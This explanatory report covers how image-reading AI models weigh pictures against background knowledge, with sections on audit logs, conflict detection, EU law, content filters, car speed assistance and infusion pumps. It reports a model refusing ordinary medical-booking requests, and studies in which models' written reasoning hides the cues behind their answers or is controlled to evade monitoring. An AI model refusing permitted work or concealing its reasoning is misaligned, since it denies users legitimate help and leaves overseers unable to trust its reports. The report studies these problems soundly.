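A balance that the developer fixed in training is the easiest to trace, because the version number identifies it, as long as the developer issues a new number whenever it retrains the model or adds a steering vector. Tracing an operator's setting also requires a history of changes to it. If users choose, the log has to record the setting for every question, since someone might switch from "best guess" to "read exactly" between questions about two packets of tablets.

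Whoever keeps the log may have a reason to alter it. A shop that rejects good photos would hold the evidence against itself, and an employee who can secretly rewrite a prompt, as someone at xAI did with Grok, might be able to edit the log too. A copy that the shop sent to the customer at the time would be much harder to falsify.

### Detecting the conflict

Ordinary software can record everything on the list except whether there was a conflict. To record that, the system has to detect that the picture and its learned prior support different answers, and a model may override a picture without detecting the disagreement.

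The simplest check is to ask the question again without the picture, which reveals what the model expects. If the question is how many kidneys a patient has, and the model answers "two" without the scan but reliably answers "one" with it, the scan changed the answer. If it answers "two" both times, either the scan shows two kidneys or the model overrode it, and someone has to look at the scan to find out which. An investigator can do that for one complaint, but a clinic network with 10,000 scans a month needs an automatic way to narrow down which ones to look at.

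Vankadaru and DuTell use a "readout" to predict, before the model has finished, which source it will follow. They take the activations partway through the network, at the position where the model will produce its answer, and convert them into a score for each of two candidate answers, such as "eagle" and "parrot". The readout is the difference between the two scores.

The researchers judge the readout by its AUROC. This is the chance that the readout favors the image more strongly in a randomly chosen conflict where the model followed the image than in one where it followed its prior. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect readout scores 1. Depending on the model, the readout scored between 0.54 and 0.89 five-eighths of the way through the network, and between 0.57 and 0.93 at three-quarters. It was weaker in models where the picture's evidence reaches the answer position later. On yes-or-no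 questions about ordinary photographs, it scored 0.88 to 0.98 in three LLaVA models, after the researchers corrected for each model's general habit of saying yes or no.

The readout needs both candidate answers in advance, so it can only predict the outcome of a conflict that is already known. It adds little once the model has answered, because anyone who knows that the picture shows an eagle and that the model's background knowledge pointed to a parrot can tell from the answer which source it followed. The readout could be more useful as an early warning in a product with a short list of possible answers, such as "one" and "two" for the number of kidneys. If the model is rented, only its developer could run the readout.

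Los Alamos National Laboratory has a method that doesn't need candidate answers. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, start from the fact that a model describing a picture writes one word at a time. For each new word, it divides its attention among a marker at the start of the input, the picture, the user's instructions and the words it has already written. The shares add up to 1. The Prelim Attention Score is the share that goes to the words already written, averaged over the H attention heads in the network's first layer:

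score = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_j A_h(j)

Here A_h(j) is the attention that head h gives to the earlier word j. A high score suggests that the model is continuing its own text. For example, after describing a table with cups, a model might add a bottle that isn't in the photo.

The researchers tested the score on three models with about seven billion weights each, using more than 10,000 everyday photos with lists of the objects in them. Its average AUROC for distinguishing invented objects from real ones was 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the best existing method, which measures attention to the picture.

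Clark (2026) reports in *Seeing Or Guessing?* that the laboratory hopes the score could eventually support checks in medical imaging. The score would need considerable adaptation for the kidney form. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues looked only for objects that are absent from the image, whereas a kidney's shape or a fifth leg is a detail of an object that is present. They also tested only open-ended descriptions and left question answering to later work. If a model's entire answer is "two", there are no earlier words, so the formula gives zero, the lowest possible score. A low score is supposed to be reassuring, but the kidney form would get a zero every time.

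The same researchers tried a method closer to asking the model without the picture, comparing how strongly it favored an object's name when shown the real photo and when shown other photos. The AUROC averaged 0.82. The method needs a separate run for each comparison photo, up to 80 in their tests, so it is too slow for routine use but practical for checking one disputed answer.

### Asking the model whether there is a conflict

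An operator could also ask the model whether its sources conflict. Jia, Du and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* with MMKC-Bench, a collection of 1,593 facts and 2,701 images. They gave models a picture with an accurate or altered description, such as a photo of the Sydney Opera House labeled as the Eiffel Tower, and asked whether there was a conflict. Four models from 2024 and 2025 were right 75% to 79% of the time on average.

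Those averages combine two kinds of mistake, missed conflicts and false alarms. InternVL3-8B detected only 44% of the conflicts in which the description gave the wrong name, but it raised a false alarm on only 5% of the accurate descriptions. GPT-4o mini detected 88% of the conflicts and raised a false alarm on 27% of the accurate descriptions.

In most products, conflicts are much rarer than in a test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures contain one. At GPT-4o mini's rates, the system would flag 88 of those 100 and 2,673 ordinary pictures, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. At InternVL's rates, about 8% would be correct, but the system would miss more than half of the conflicts. Because most flags would be wrong in both cases, a log of them would be a poor guide to what went wrong.

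The test also made detection easier than it would be with a scan. The false information was written next to the picture and the researchers asked about it directly, whereas a scan of a fused kidney has no caption that could conflict with the image.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator could save that text, but it is weak evidence of what produced the answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed models scenes with a polygon whose color the models identified correctly. They then added marks indicating a wrong color, without changing the polygon. Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched to the wrong color in 44 of 50 scenes. In 40 of those 44, its explanation didn't mention the marks, so anyone checking the log would find what looked like a plain observation of the polygon's color.

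When the researchers also added a misleading written hint, the model gave the suggested wrong answer in 49 scenes. It usually mentioned the hint, but 41 of the 49 explanations still left out the marks in the picture. The researchers then told the model to give its evidence and acknowledge any such cues. On 40 comparable scenes, the model still got 39 wrong, although every wrong answer came with an acknowledgment. A model can therefore explain its answers more candidly without making them more accurate.

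Qwen3.5-9B did much better than its predecessor, following the marks in eight of 48 scenes and not mentioning them in two. The predecessor's results therefore don't hold for every model, but GPT-5.4 also never mentioned the unannounced symbols that swayed its programming answers. A learned prior may be even harder for a model to report than a planted cue, because nothing in the request points to it.

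Written reasoning can still affect the answer. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false statement about the picture at the start of the reasoning of ten open models. On everyday scenes that the models could solve unaided, they were right 94% of the time after a statement with no content, but recovered from the false statement only 50% of the time. When the evidence was a text instead of a picture, they recovered 86% of the time. An investigator can therefore learn from the reasoning what a model took to be true, but not whether it got that from the picture. The models that accepted the false statement also kept attending to the picture, which is a reason not to treat attention as proof that a model used what it saw.

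A correct answer doesn't show which source the model followed. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that some correct answers rest on reasoning that the picture doesn't support, and some wrong answers follow accurate descriptions of it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that the models it examined, which bring visual material into their reasoning, largely ignored that material.

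Reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings from testing leading models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI studied agents that carry out long tasks, so its results don't measure how models explain their reading of pictures. But if a model reads a scan without writing any reasoning, there is no reasoning to save. AISI also says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning,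 so it belongs in an audit trail when it exists, as a clue to investigate.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft notes on the Act, explains that Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs under providers' control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

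A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. The provider of a scan reader is normally the software firm, even if another company trained the model inside it. Training the underlying model does not by itself bring a company under these articles. The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. Someone who uses a description app for personal purposes is not a deployer and has no logging duty.

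The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The second is AI that is itself a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. A scan reader sold as a medical device would usually belong to the second group. The systems used by a returns desk or a newspaper's photo checker, and a general description app, would normally belong to neither, so the Act would not require logs for most of the disputes described so far.

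The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a law postponing them entered into force six days earlier, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems (the Annex III group) and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also provides for the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so the logging duties for scan readers could still change.

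Even when the rules apply, they may not require a record of the balance setting. Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and "substantial modifications", monitoring the product after sale, and monitoring by the deployer. A change of setting that can turn "one" kidney into "two" seems relevant to risk. But a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. If the software firm tested its scan reader at two settings and documented both, a hospital that switched between them would not be making a substantial modification. This part of the rule is therefore less likely to cover a planned control than an improvised one.

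The Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as aai-institute's *record keeping* points out. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The text of Article 12 doesn't support applying such a list to all high-risk systems, though BAUER GROUP presents a similar one as the minimum for them. The Act's list includes neither settings nor conflicts. A firm could log the time and result of every scan, omit the system prompt, and argue that it had complied. The technical standards could close this gap by naming the settings that a log must include.

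The retention period is also short for medicine. A fused kidney may go unnoticed until an operation years later. The hospital will probably still have the scan, but the log showing which model read it, and with what prompt, could be gone after six months unless another rule or the hospital's own policy requires keeping it longer.

### Telling the user at once

A notice given with the answer could prevent harm that an audit trail would only explain afterwards. For example, the scan reader could note that the scan seems to show one fused kidney, although most people have two. The radiologist would then know exactly what to check, which would not be clear from a vague message about low confidence.

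A notice can also serve as evidence. If the returns desk tells a customer that the photo seems to show a crack but that most returned kettles are sound, the customer has a record that doesn't depend on the shop's log. A patient would have such a record only if the hospital passed the notice on.

No published trial seems to have tested whether notices about conflicts between a picture and a model's background knowledge help people. The closest is a trial by Chen and colleagues, in which blind and low-vision people spotted more unreliable claims when they could tell where several descriptions disagreed.

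False alarms are likely to be the main practical problem. In the example with GPT-4o mini's rates, the system would produce 2,761 notices to catch 88 conflicts. If each notice took a minute to check, staff would spend 46 hours, or about half an hour per real conflict. A hospital might accept that for conflicts about fused kidneys, but a shop would not for conflicts about cushion colors. People may also stop reading the notices because nearly all of them are wrong, and would then miss the real conflicts.

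Telling the model to look harder for conflicts could make this worse. When Lyu and colleagues prompted models to check the statements in their reasoning, the models began to "correct" true ones. Training models on examples of recovery from a false statement worked better, and the trained models also checked statements presented in a way they hadn't seen in training. A developer is better placed than an operator to provide that training, but the operator still has to decide how many false alarms its staff can handle.

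### The cost of keeping pictures

The photo is the most valuable part of the audit trail and the most intrusive. A photo of a tablet packet may show a name, an address and part of a bedroom. If an app that describes photos for blind people kept every photo for six months in case of a dispute, one data breach could expose the homes of thousands of users who had never raised one.

The app could instead keep a fingerprint of each photo, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, and in practice nobody can rebuild the photo from the code. The app would delete its copy and leave the original on the user's phone. If the user later disputed an answer, the app could check that the user's photo matched the code, shrink it as before and repeat the question. This would not be possible if the user had deleted the photo or kept only a copy that a messaging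 service had compressed.

Hospitals already keep scans for medical reasons, so their logs need only a reference to the scan, its digital fingerprint and the steps used to prepare it for the model. A shop could keep a customer's photo until the deadline for disputing the refund, then delete it.

An operator that wants to learn how often its model overrides pictures has to keep some of them for longer. A small random sample, which staff check by eye and then delete, would give a better estimate than keeping only the pictures in which the system detected a conflict, since those leave out every conflict it missed. The random sample would also expose far fewer people.

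## What other adjustable safety settings have taught

No company seems to have published the results of letting customers adjust how a model weighs pictures against background knowledge. The closest comparisons are content filters on rented AI models, speed-limit warnings in European cars, and dose limits on hospital infusion pumps. Companies and regulators have already divided control of these safety settings between several parties.

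### Content filters on rented models

A content filter is a separate program that scores what people send to an AI model, or what the model replies, and blocks anything that scores too high. Businesses that use Google's models through its Gemini API choose the cutoff themselves. Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous activities and attempts to get around the filters. For each, a business can block only content with a high probability of being unsafe, extend the block to medium or low probabilities, or turn the filter off. These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google always blocks a few core harms, such as content that endangers children, whatever the settings.

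Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure service and rents them to customers, which puts it between the developer and the operator. Its filters cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and grade content as safe, low, medium or high in severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default blocks medium and high. Any customer can move the cutoff by a level, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or to have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" can apply, and in late 2025 Microsoft was not accepting new ones, so a new business could loosen its filters but not remove them.

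The two companies also differ in what an operator can record. Microsoft can attach to each reply the content's category, its severity and whether it was blocked, even at levels where the operator has disabled blocking. On Google's cloud platform, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the default Off setting returns no scores. Another setting removes the blocking but still returns the scores, and Google restricts who can use it. An operator that accepts the default therefore has no record of what a filter would have caught. A balance setting should let operators keep such a record, so that a shop that doesn't want its model to mention conflicts to customers can still log them.

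Microsoft also keeps its own records. Its monitoring system checks for signs of abuse, and Microsoft may store flagged requests and replies for its employees to review. Customers need approval to turn this storage off, and can then confirm in their accounts that it is off. Operators of a scan reader might want the same kind of proof that patients' images aren't being stored.

### Changing defaults and confusing labels

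An operator's safety settings can change without the operator touching them, because the company that provides the model can change the defaults. Google's *Safety settings* for PaLM, an earlier family of models, describes filters that by default blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google now leaves its adjustable filters off by default because it considers the newer models safe enough without them. Microsoft made the opposite change to its detector for attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The detector was off by default in an older Microsoft guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, and is now on by default.

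Both changes may be sensible, but a business that tested its product under the old default would have to test it again, and might not know that. One list in Google's cloud documentation still marks the medium cutoff as the default, although elsewhere the same page gives the default as Off.

The names of the levels are also confusing. The Low setting flags everything from low severity upward, so it blocks the most, while High flags only high-severity content. Microsoft's configuration guide describes this correctly, but its overview of the filters calls Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". An administrator who relied on the overview and chose High for a children's app would get the loosest filter available without approval.

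Users could misread a control labeled "image reliance: high" in the same way. It could mean that the model readily accepts what a picture shows, or that it requires strong evidence from a picture before accepting it. A label that describes the result, such as "read exactly", is harder to misread.

Even a clearly labeled level can behave differently in two places. Google's cloud filters score both how likely content is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. By default, filters set in code block content based on both scores, while those set in the web console use only probability. The basic Gemini API also uses only probability. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score as more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up," though many people would consider the second more severe. Under the returns desk's cost rule, the more severe harm would call for a lower cutoff,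 so one probability cutoff can't suit both.

One setting can also override another. On Azure, an operator can set filters on both a model and an agent built on it, but the agent's settings completely replace the model's. If one team puts a strict violence filter on the model and another gives its agent a loose one, only the loose one applies. If the agent's settings don't cover the requests it sends to other software, nothing checks those requests for violence. A hard limit on how a scan reader treats images would need a rule that later settings can tighten the limit but never loosen it.

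An Azure operator can choose a different filter for each text request, but if a request includes an image, Azure ignores that choice and applies the default filter. For models that accept images, Microsoft also screens for requests to identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. Blind users of Be My AI disputed this kind of restriction.

### What a filter can't change

Google writes that its filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior". When a filter blocks a reply, it deletes the text without giving the model any feedback. A setting that balances what the model sees against its background knowledge would have to act on the model itself, because it is supposed to change which answer the model reaches. If a model reading a scan answered that there were two kidneys when the image showed a single fused one, a filter could block the answer, but it couldn't make the model detect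 the fused kidney.

In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, a customer, Mujtaba (2026), complained that a model refused ordinary requests about booking medical appointments, although he had set the violence and self-harm filters to block as little as he could. Azure's filters normally return an error code, but Mujtaba received a polite refusal, so it probably came from the model's training, which no filter setting can undo.

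Mujtaba could at least see that something was wrong. Failures of a balance setting are much harder to notice, so operators who manage their filters well may not manage the balance setting well. It is also unclear how well operators manage filters, since neither company seems to publish how many customers change them or what happens when they do.

### A car with a camera and a map

Intelligent speed assistance is a closer match, because it has to settle conflicts between a car's camera, which reads road signs, and its stored digital map, which lists the limit for each road. The system shows drivers the speed limit and warns them, or slows the car, when they exceed it. The camera is right if roadworks have lowered a limit from 80 to 50 km/h and the map is out of date, but the map is right if the camera has picked up a sign meant for a side road. The EU has required the system on new cars since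 July 2024.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers use a camera, a map or both. It calls the combination of camera, satellite positioning and maps the most reliable option. It sets tests that the finished car has to pass, but has no rule about which source takes priority when they disagree.

In one test, examiners put up speed-limit signs that are missing from the car's map. The car must display each sign's limit within two seconds of passing it. The test is meant to ensure that cars recognize temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. A manufacturer can pass with a camera or with live data from other vehicles, but not with a stored map alone. The regulation thus requires cars to respond to clear new evidence but lets engineers decide how.

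The other main test is a drive of up to 400 km on public roads. At least a quarter of the route must be in towns, a quarter on rural roads and a quarter on motorways or similar roads, and at least 15% must be in the dark. The score is

accuracy = distance with the correct limit / total distance

It must reach 90% overall and 80% on each type of road. The second requirement stops a manufacturer from using good results on motorways to make up for poor ones in towns. GPT-5, which did far worse on altered medical pictures than on altered industrial ones, would have failed a test built this way.

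The same kind of rule for images could require a developer to show that its model reports clear but unexpected features often enough in each field of use. The developer could choose its own training method, and nobody would have to agree on how much weight the model should give the image relative to its background knowledge.

However, the road test leaves out stretches where a sign is missing, partly hidden or ambiguous, unless the manufacturer asks to count them. Those are the places where a car most needs a good way to choose between its sources. There, the car can display an assumed speed limit, but it must put a prominent question mark beside the number. The driver gets a best guess and a warning together, which is close to what participants asked for in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diary study of blind users. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed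 Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025), an industry guideline, lists assumed limits among the topics that the regulation does not define well enough.

The regulation also covers outdated knowledge. A manufacturer must keep the system's accuracy at the required level for 14 years after building the car. If the system uses a map, the manufacturer must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. A developer that set a fixed balance between images and background knowledge could take on a similar duty to update its models with new logos and shirts.

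### What the driver can switch off

The driver can overrule the system at any time. If the car slows itself, pressing the accelerator harder suspends the control until, for example, the speed falls back to the limit or the car detects a lower limit. The driver can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time someone starts the car. Turning it back on before then can't take more steps than turning it off. Drivers can choose a firmer control if the manufacturer offers one.

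The driver can therefore switch the system off for one trip, while the regulator sets the default for every trip. Someone who dislikes the system and drives twice a day has to switch it off about 730 times a year. That is a nuisance, but it prevents a single moment of annoyance from removing the protection for the life of the car. A blind user's request for a guess should similarly reset after one photo. Repeating the request for each of 20 cans in a row would be exhausting, though, so an app might keep the setting until the user closes the camera.

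Drivers can also check the car's answer by looking at the road, while a blind user can't check a photo and a patient can't check a scan. Letting people overrule the system is therefore safer in a car, if the driver is paying attention. But some drivers switch the warnings off because they want to speed. A blind woman reading a packet of tablets gains nothing from a wrong answer, so an app has less reason to keep turning a setting back on against her wishes.

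Cars mostly don't keep records of individual speeding incidents, because the regulation forbids the system from keeping data it doesn't need to function or to meet other vehicle rules. Manufacturers must report what share of driving time or distance the system is on, how often drivers override the limit, and how long they leave the system on before switching it off. National authorities combine these figures and were due to send them to the Commission every six months for two years from July 2024. An AI service could report the same things about a balance setting without storing anyone's pictures.

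### Wrong limits on real roads

In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization, published road tests of three cars. It measured accuracy by distance, as the regulation does, and also checked whether each car displayed the right speed limit whenever the limit changed. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that the worst car was right for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes, while the best was right for 98.39% of the distance and at 90.3% of the changes.

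The two measures can give different scores for the same drive. Suppose a car passes ten changes of speed limit in 100 km, gets two of them wrong, and shows the wrong limit for 2 km each time. It is right for 96% of the distance but at only 80% of the changes. A driver is likely to remember the two mistakes, because a change of limit is when the display is useful. Testing a scan reader mostly on ordinary patients has the same flaw as measuring by distance, because nearly all the score comes from cases that were never in doubt.

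Both measures would be useful for AI models. A draft protocol from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, gave equal points for accuracy by distance and accuracy at changes, and required more than 80% on each (Euro NCAP, 2024). The worst car in Thatcham's test, which Auto Express identifies as the MG ZS, would have failed the requirement for accuracy at changes if it had done no better on Euro NCAP's roads.

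All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in British law, including 5 mph and 100 mph. A car may brake or accelerate harshly if its adaptive cruise control, which sets its speed automatically, acts on such a reading. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, wants manufacturers to discard readings outside the limits each country recognizes. In effect, this would let background knowledge overrule the camera. No single adjustment would correct both this error and the one at roadworks, where the car needs to trust its camera more. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham recommends improving the cameras, the maps and the way cars combine them.

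Al-Ani told Auto Express that such errors are "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off". Van der Laan and colleagues also warn in their industry guideline that wrong alerts encourage drivers to switch the system off completely. But Thatcham's road tests measured the cars rather than their drivers, so they don't show how many people turn the system off, or how many would do so even if the warnings were accurate.

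Surveys about related systems suggest that drivers don't reject help in general. In FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), 69% of drivers said they used adaptive cruise control often or always, and only 12.8% actively switched it off. They rated it well for reliability and comfort. *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), from IIHS, a US research group funded by insurers, reports that about half of drivers would accept a system that actively slowed the car. Brake, a British road-safety charity, found considerable support for requiring speed assistance but warned that designers must avoid annoying people. These findings make complaints about wrong limits more believable as a reason drivers switch speed assistance off.

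Changing a rule that covers every car can be slow. Thatcham wants regulators to test accuracy where speed limits change as part of approval. In December 2025, the Commission proposed creating a category of small electric cars and freezing their safety standards for ten years. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns against the freeze, points out that these cars mostly travel in towns and lists speed assistance among the technologies at stake (ETSC, 2026). If the freeze became law, a better test might not reach these cars until the late 2030s. A hard limit on how AI models treat images could become outdated in the same way, and the models change much faster than cars.

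### Dose limits on infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The manufacturer of a "smart" pump builds in software that checks doses, and the hospital supplies a drug library, a list of acceptable doses for each drug and type of ward. The nurse selects the drug and enters the dose. If the dose is outside a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. If it is outside a hard limit, the pump won't start until the nurse changes the dose. The pump logs the warnings and what the nurse did next.

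Suppose a hospital's infusion pumps have a soft limit of 10 mg an hour for a painkiller and a hard limit of 50. A nurse who types 55 instead of 5.5 has to correct the mistake. A nurse who enters 12 for a patient used to strong painkillers gets a warning, confirms the dose and carries on. But if a nurse types 8 instead of 3, the pump gives no warning, because 8 is an ordinary dose for someone else. The limits are based on patients in general, so they can't confirm that a dose is right for this patient.

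Of the three precedents, this one is closest to how a hospital might want to divide control of a scan reader. The company builds the mechanism, the hospital sets the limits for its own wards, and a trained person makes the final decision within them. A soft limit also works like a notice that a picture contradicts background knowledge. The pump's task is simpler, though, because it only compares a typed number with a list, whereas the scan reader must first recognize that the scan shows something unusual.

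The results have been mixed. Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues (2005), in *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients*, turned the pumps' warnings on and off in alternating periods in one hospital's heart-surgery units. There were 2.03 serious medication errors per 100 patient-days of pump use with the warnings off and 2.41 with them on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One likely reason the warnings didn't reduce errors is that nurses bypassed the drug library in 25% of infusions while the warnings were on. The library's limits, hard or soft, don't apply to doses entered without it.

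That trial is old, and one hospital can't represent all hospitals. Ohashi, Dalleur and colleagues reviewed later research in *Benefits and Risks of Using Smart Pumps to Reduce Medication Error Rates* (2014) and concluded that the pumps reduce programming errors but don't eliminate them. They found hard limits more effective than soft ones, because nurses often overrode the soft ones.

Frequent overrides don't prove that nurses are careless. Suppose a pump gives 1,000 warnings, and only 20 concern real mistakes. A nurse who corrected all 20 and overrode the rest would have an override rate of 98%. A nurse who had stopped reading the warnings closely and caught only ten of the mistakes would have a rate of 99%, and would have let ten wrong doses through. Hospitals have to check a sample of the overrides to learn whether they were justified, and a hospital that logged how often radiologists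 dismissed conflict notices would have to do the same.

The figures show where a limit is badly placed. If nurses override the same warning for the same drug hundreds of times and a pharmacist finds the doses were fine, the hospital should move the limit so that fewer pointless warnings distract nurses from the useful ones. An operator could tune a scan reader's notices in the same way if someone had time to review them.

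Formal rules can also fail without much visible harm. Schnock, Dykes and colleagues (2017) watched nurses give 1,164 infusions at ten hospitals for *The Frequency of Intravenous Medication Administration Errors Related to Smart Infusion Pumps*. They found at least one error in 60% of the infusions, including labeling mistakes and cases where nurses had bypassed the pump's checks. Many of the errors broke hospital policy but put patients in little danger, and the researchers rated only five as serious enough to need extra monitoring or cause temporary harm. The small number is reassuring, but a rare mistake of this kind can still kill someone, and 1,164 infusions are too few to measure how often that happens.

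### Where a hard limit makes sense

A British car can safely discard a speed-limit reading of 100 mph, because no road in the country has that limit. A drug pump can block a dose a hundred times the usual one, because such a dose is almost always a mistake. But an AI that reads scans has no such reason to reject a finding of a single fused kidney, because about one person in 500 has one.

Suppose the AI reader detects every fused kidney but also wrongly reports one in 500 normal pairs as fused. Among 500 patients, it would report about one real fused kidney and one false one. A hard limit that always changed the answer to "two" would remove both reports. About half of its corrections would then be wrong, and those would be the cases the surgeon most needed to know about. A soft limit that sent both scans back to a radiologist would add about two checks per 500 patients without discarding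 the real case.

A hard limit should stop a model from concluding a value only if that value is practically impossible. Hard limits on how the model reports its conclusions can apply more widely, because a rule against misreporting a clear reading works even when the reading is unusual.

The road tests and drug libraries also depend on someone knowing the right answer, or at least an acceptable range. Staff can open a parcel and look at the kettle, and a surgeon can find out how many kidneys a patient has. Operators could build tests for those products much as regulators did for cars. But if someone asks an ambiguous question about watermelons, inspecting a red one won't show what they meant.

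Testing an AI on disputed photographs is even harder than testing it on speed limits. A road authority can supply the correct answers for speed limits because it lawfully sets them. But a government can't be trusted to supply the correct answer for a photograph that appears to show its own police firing on a crowd.
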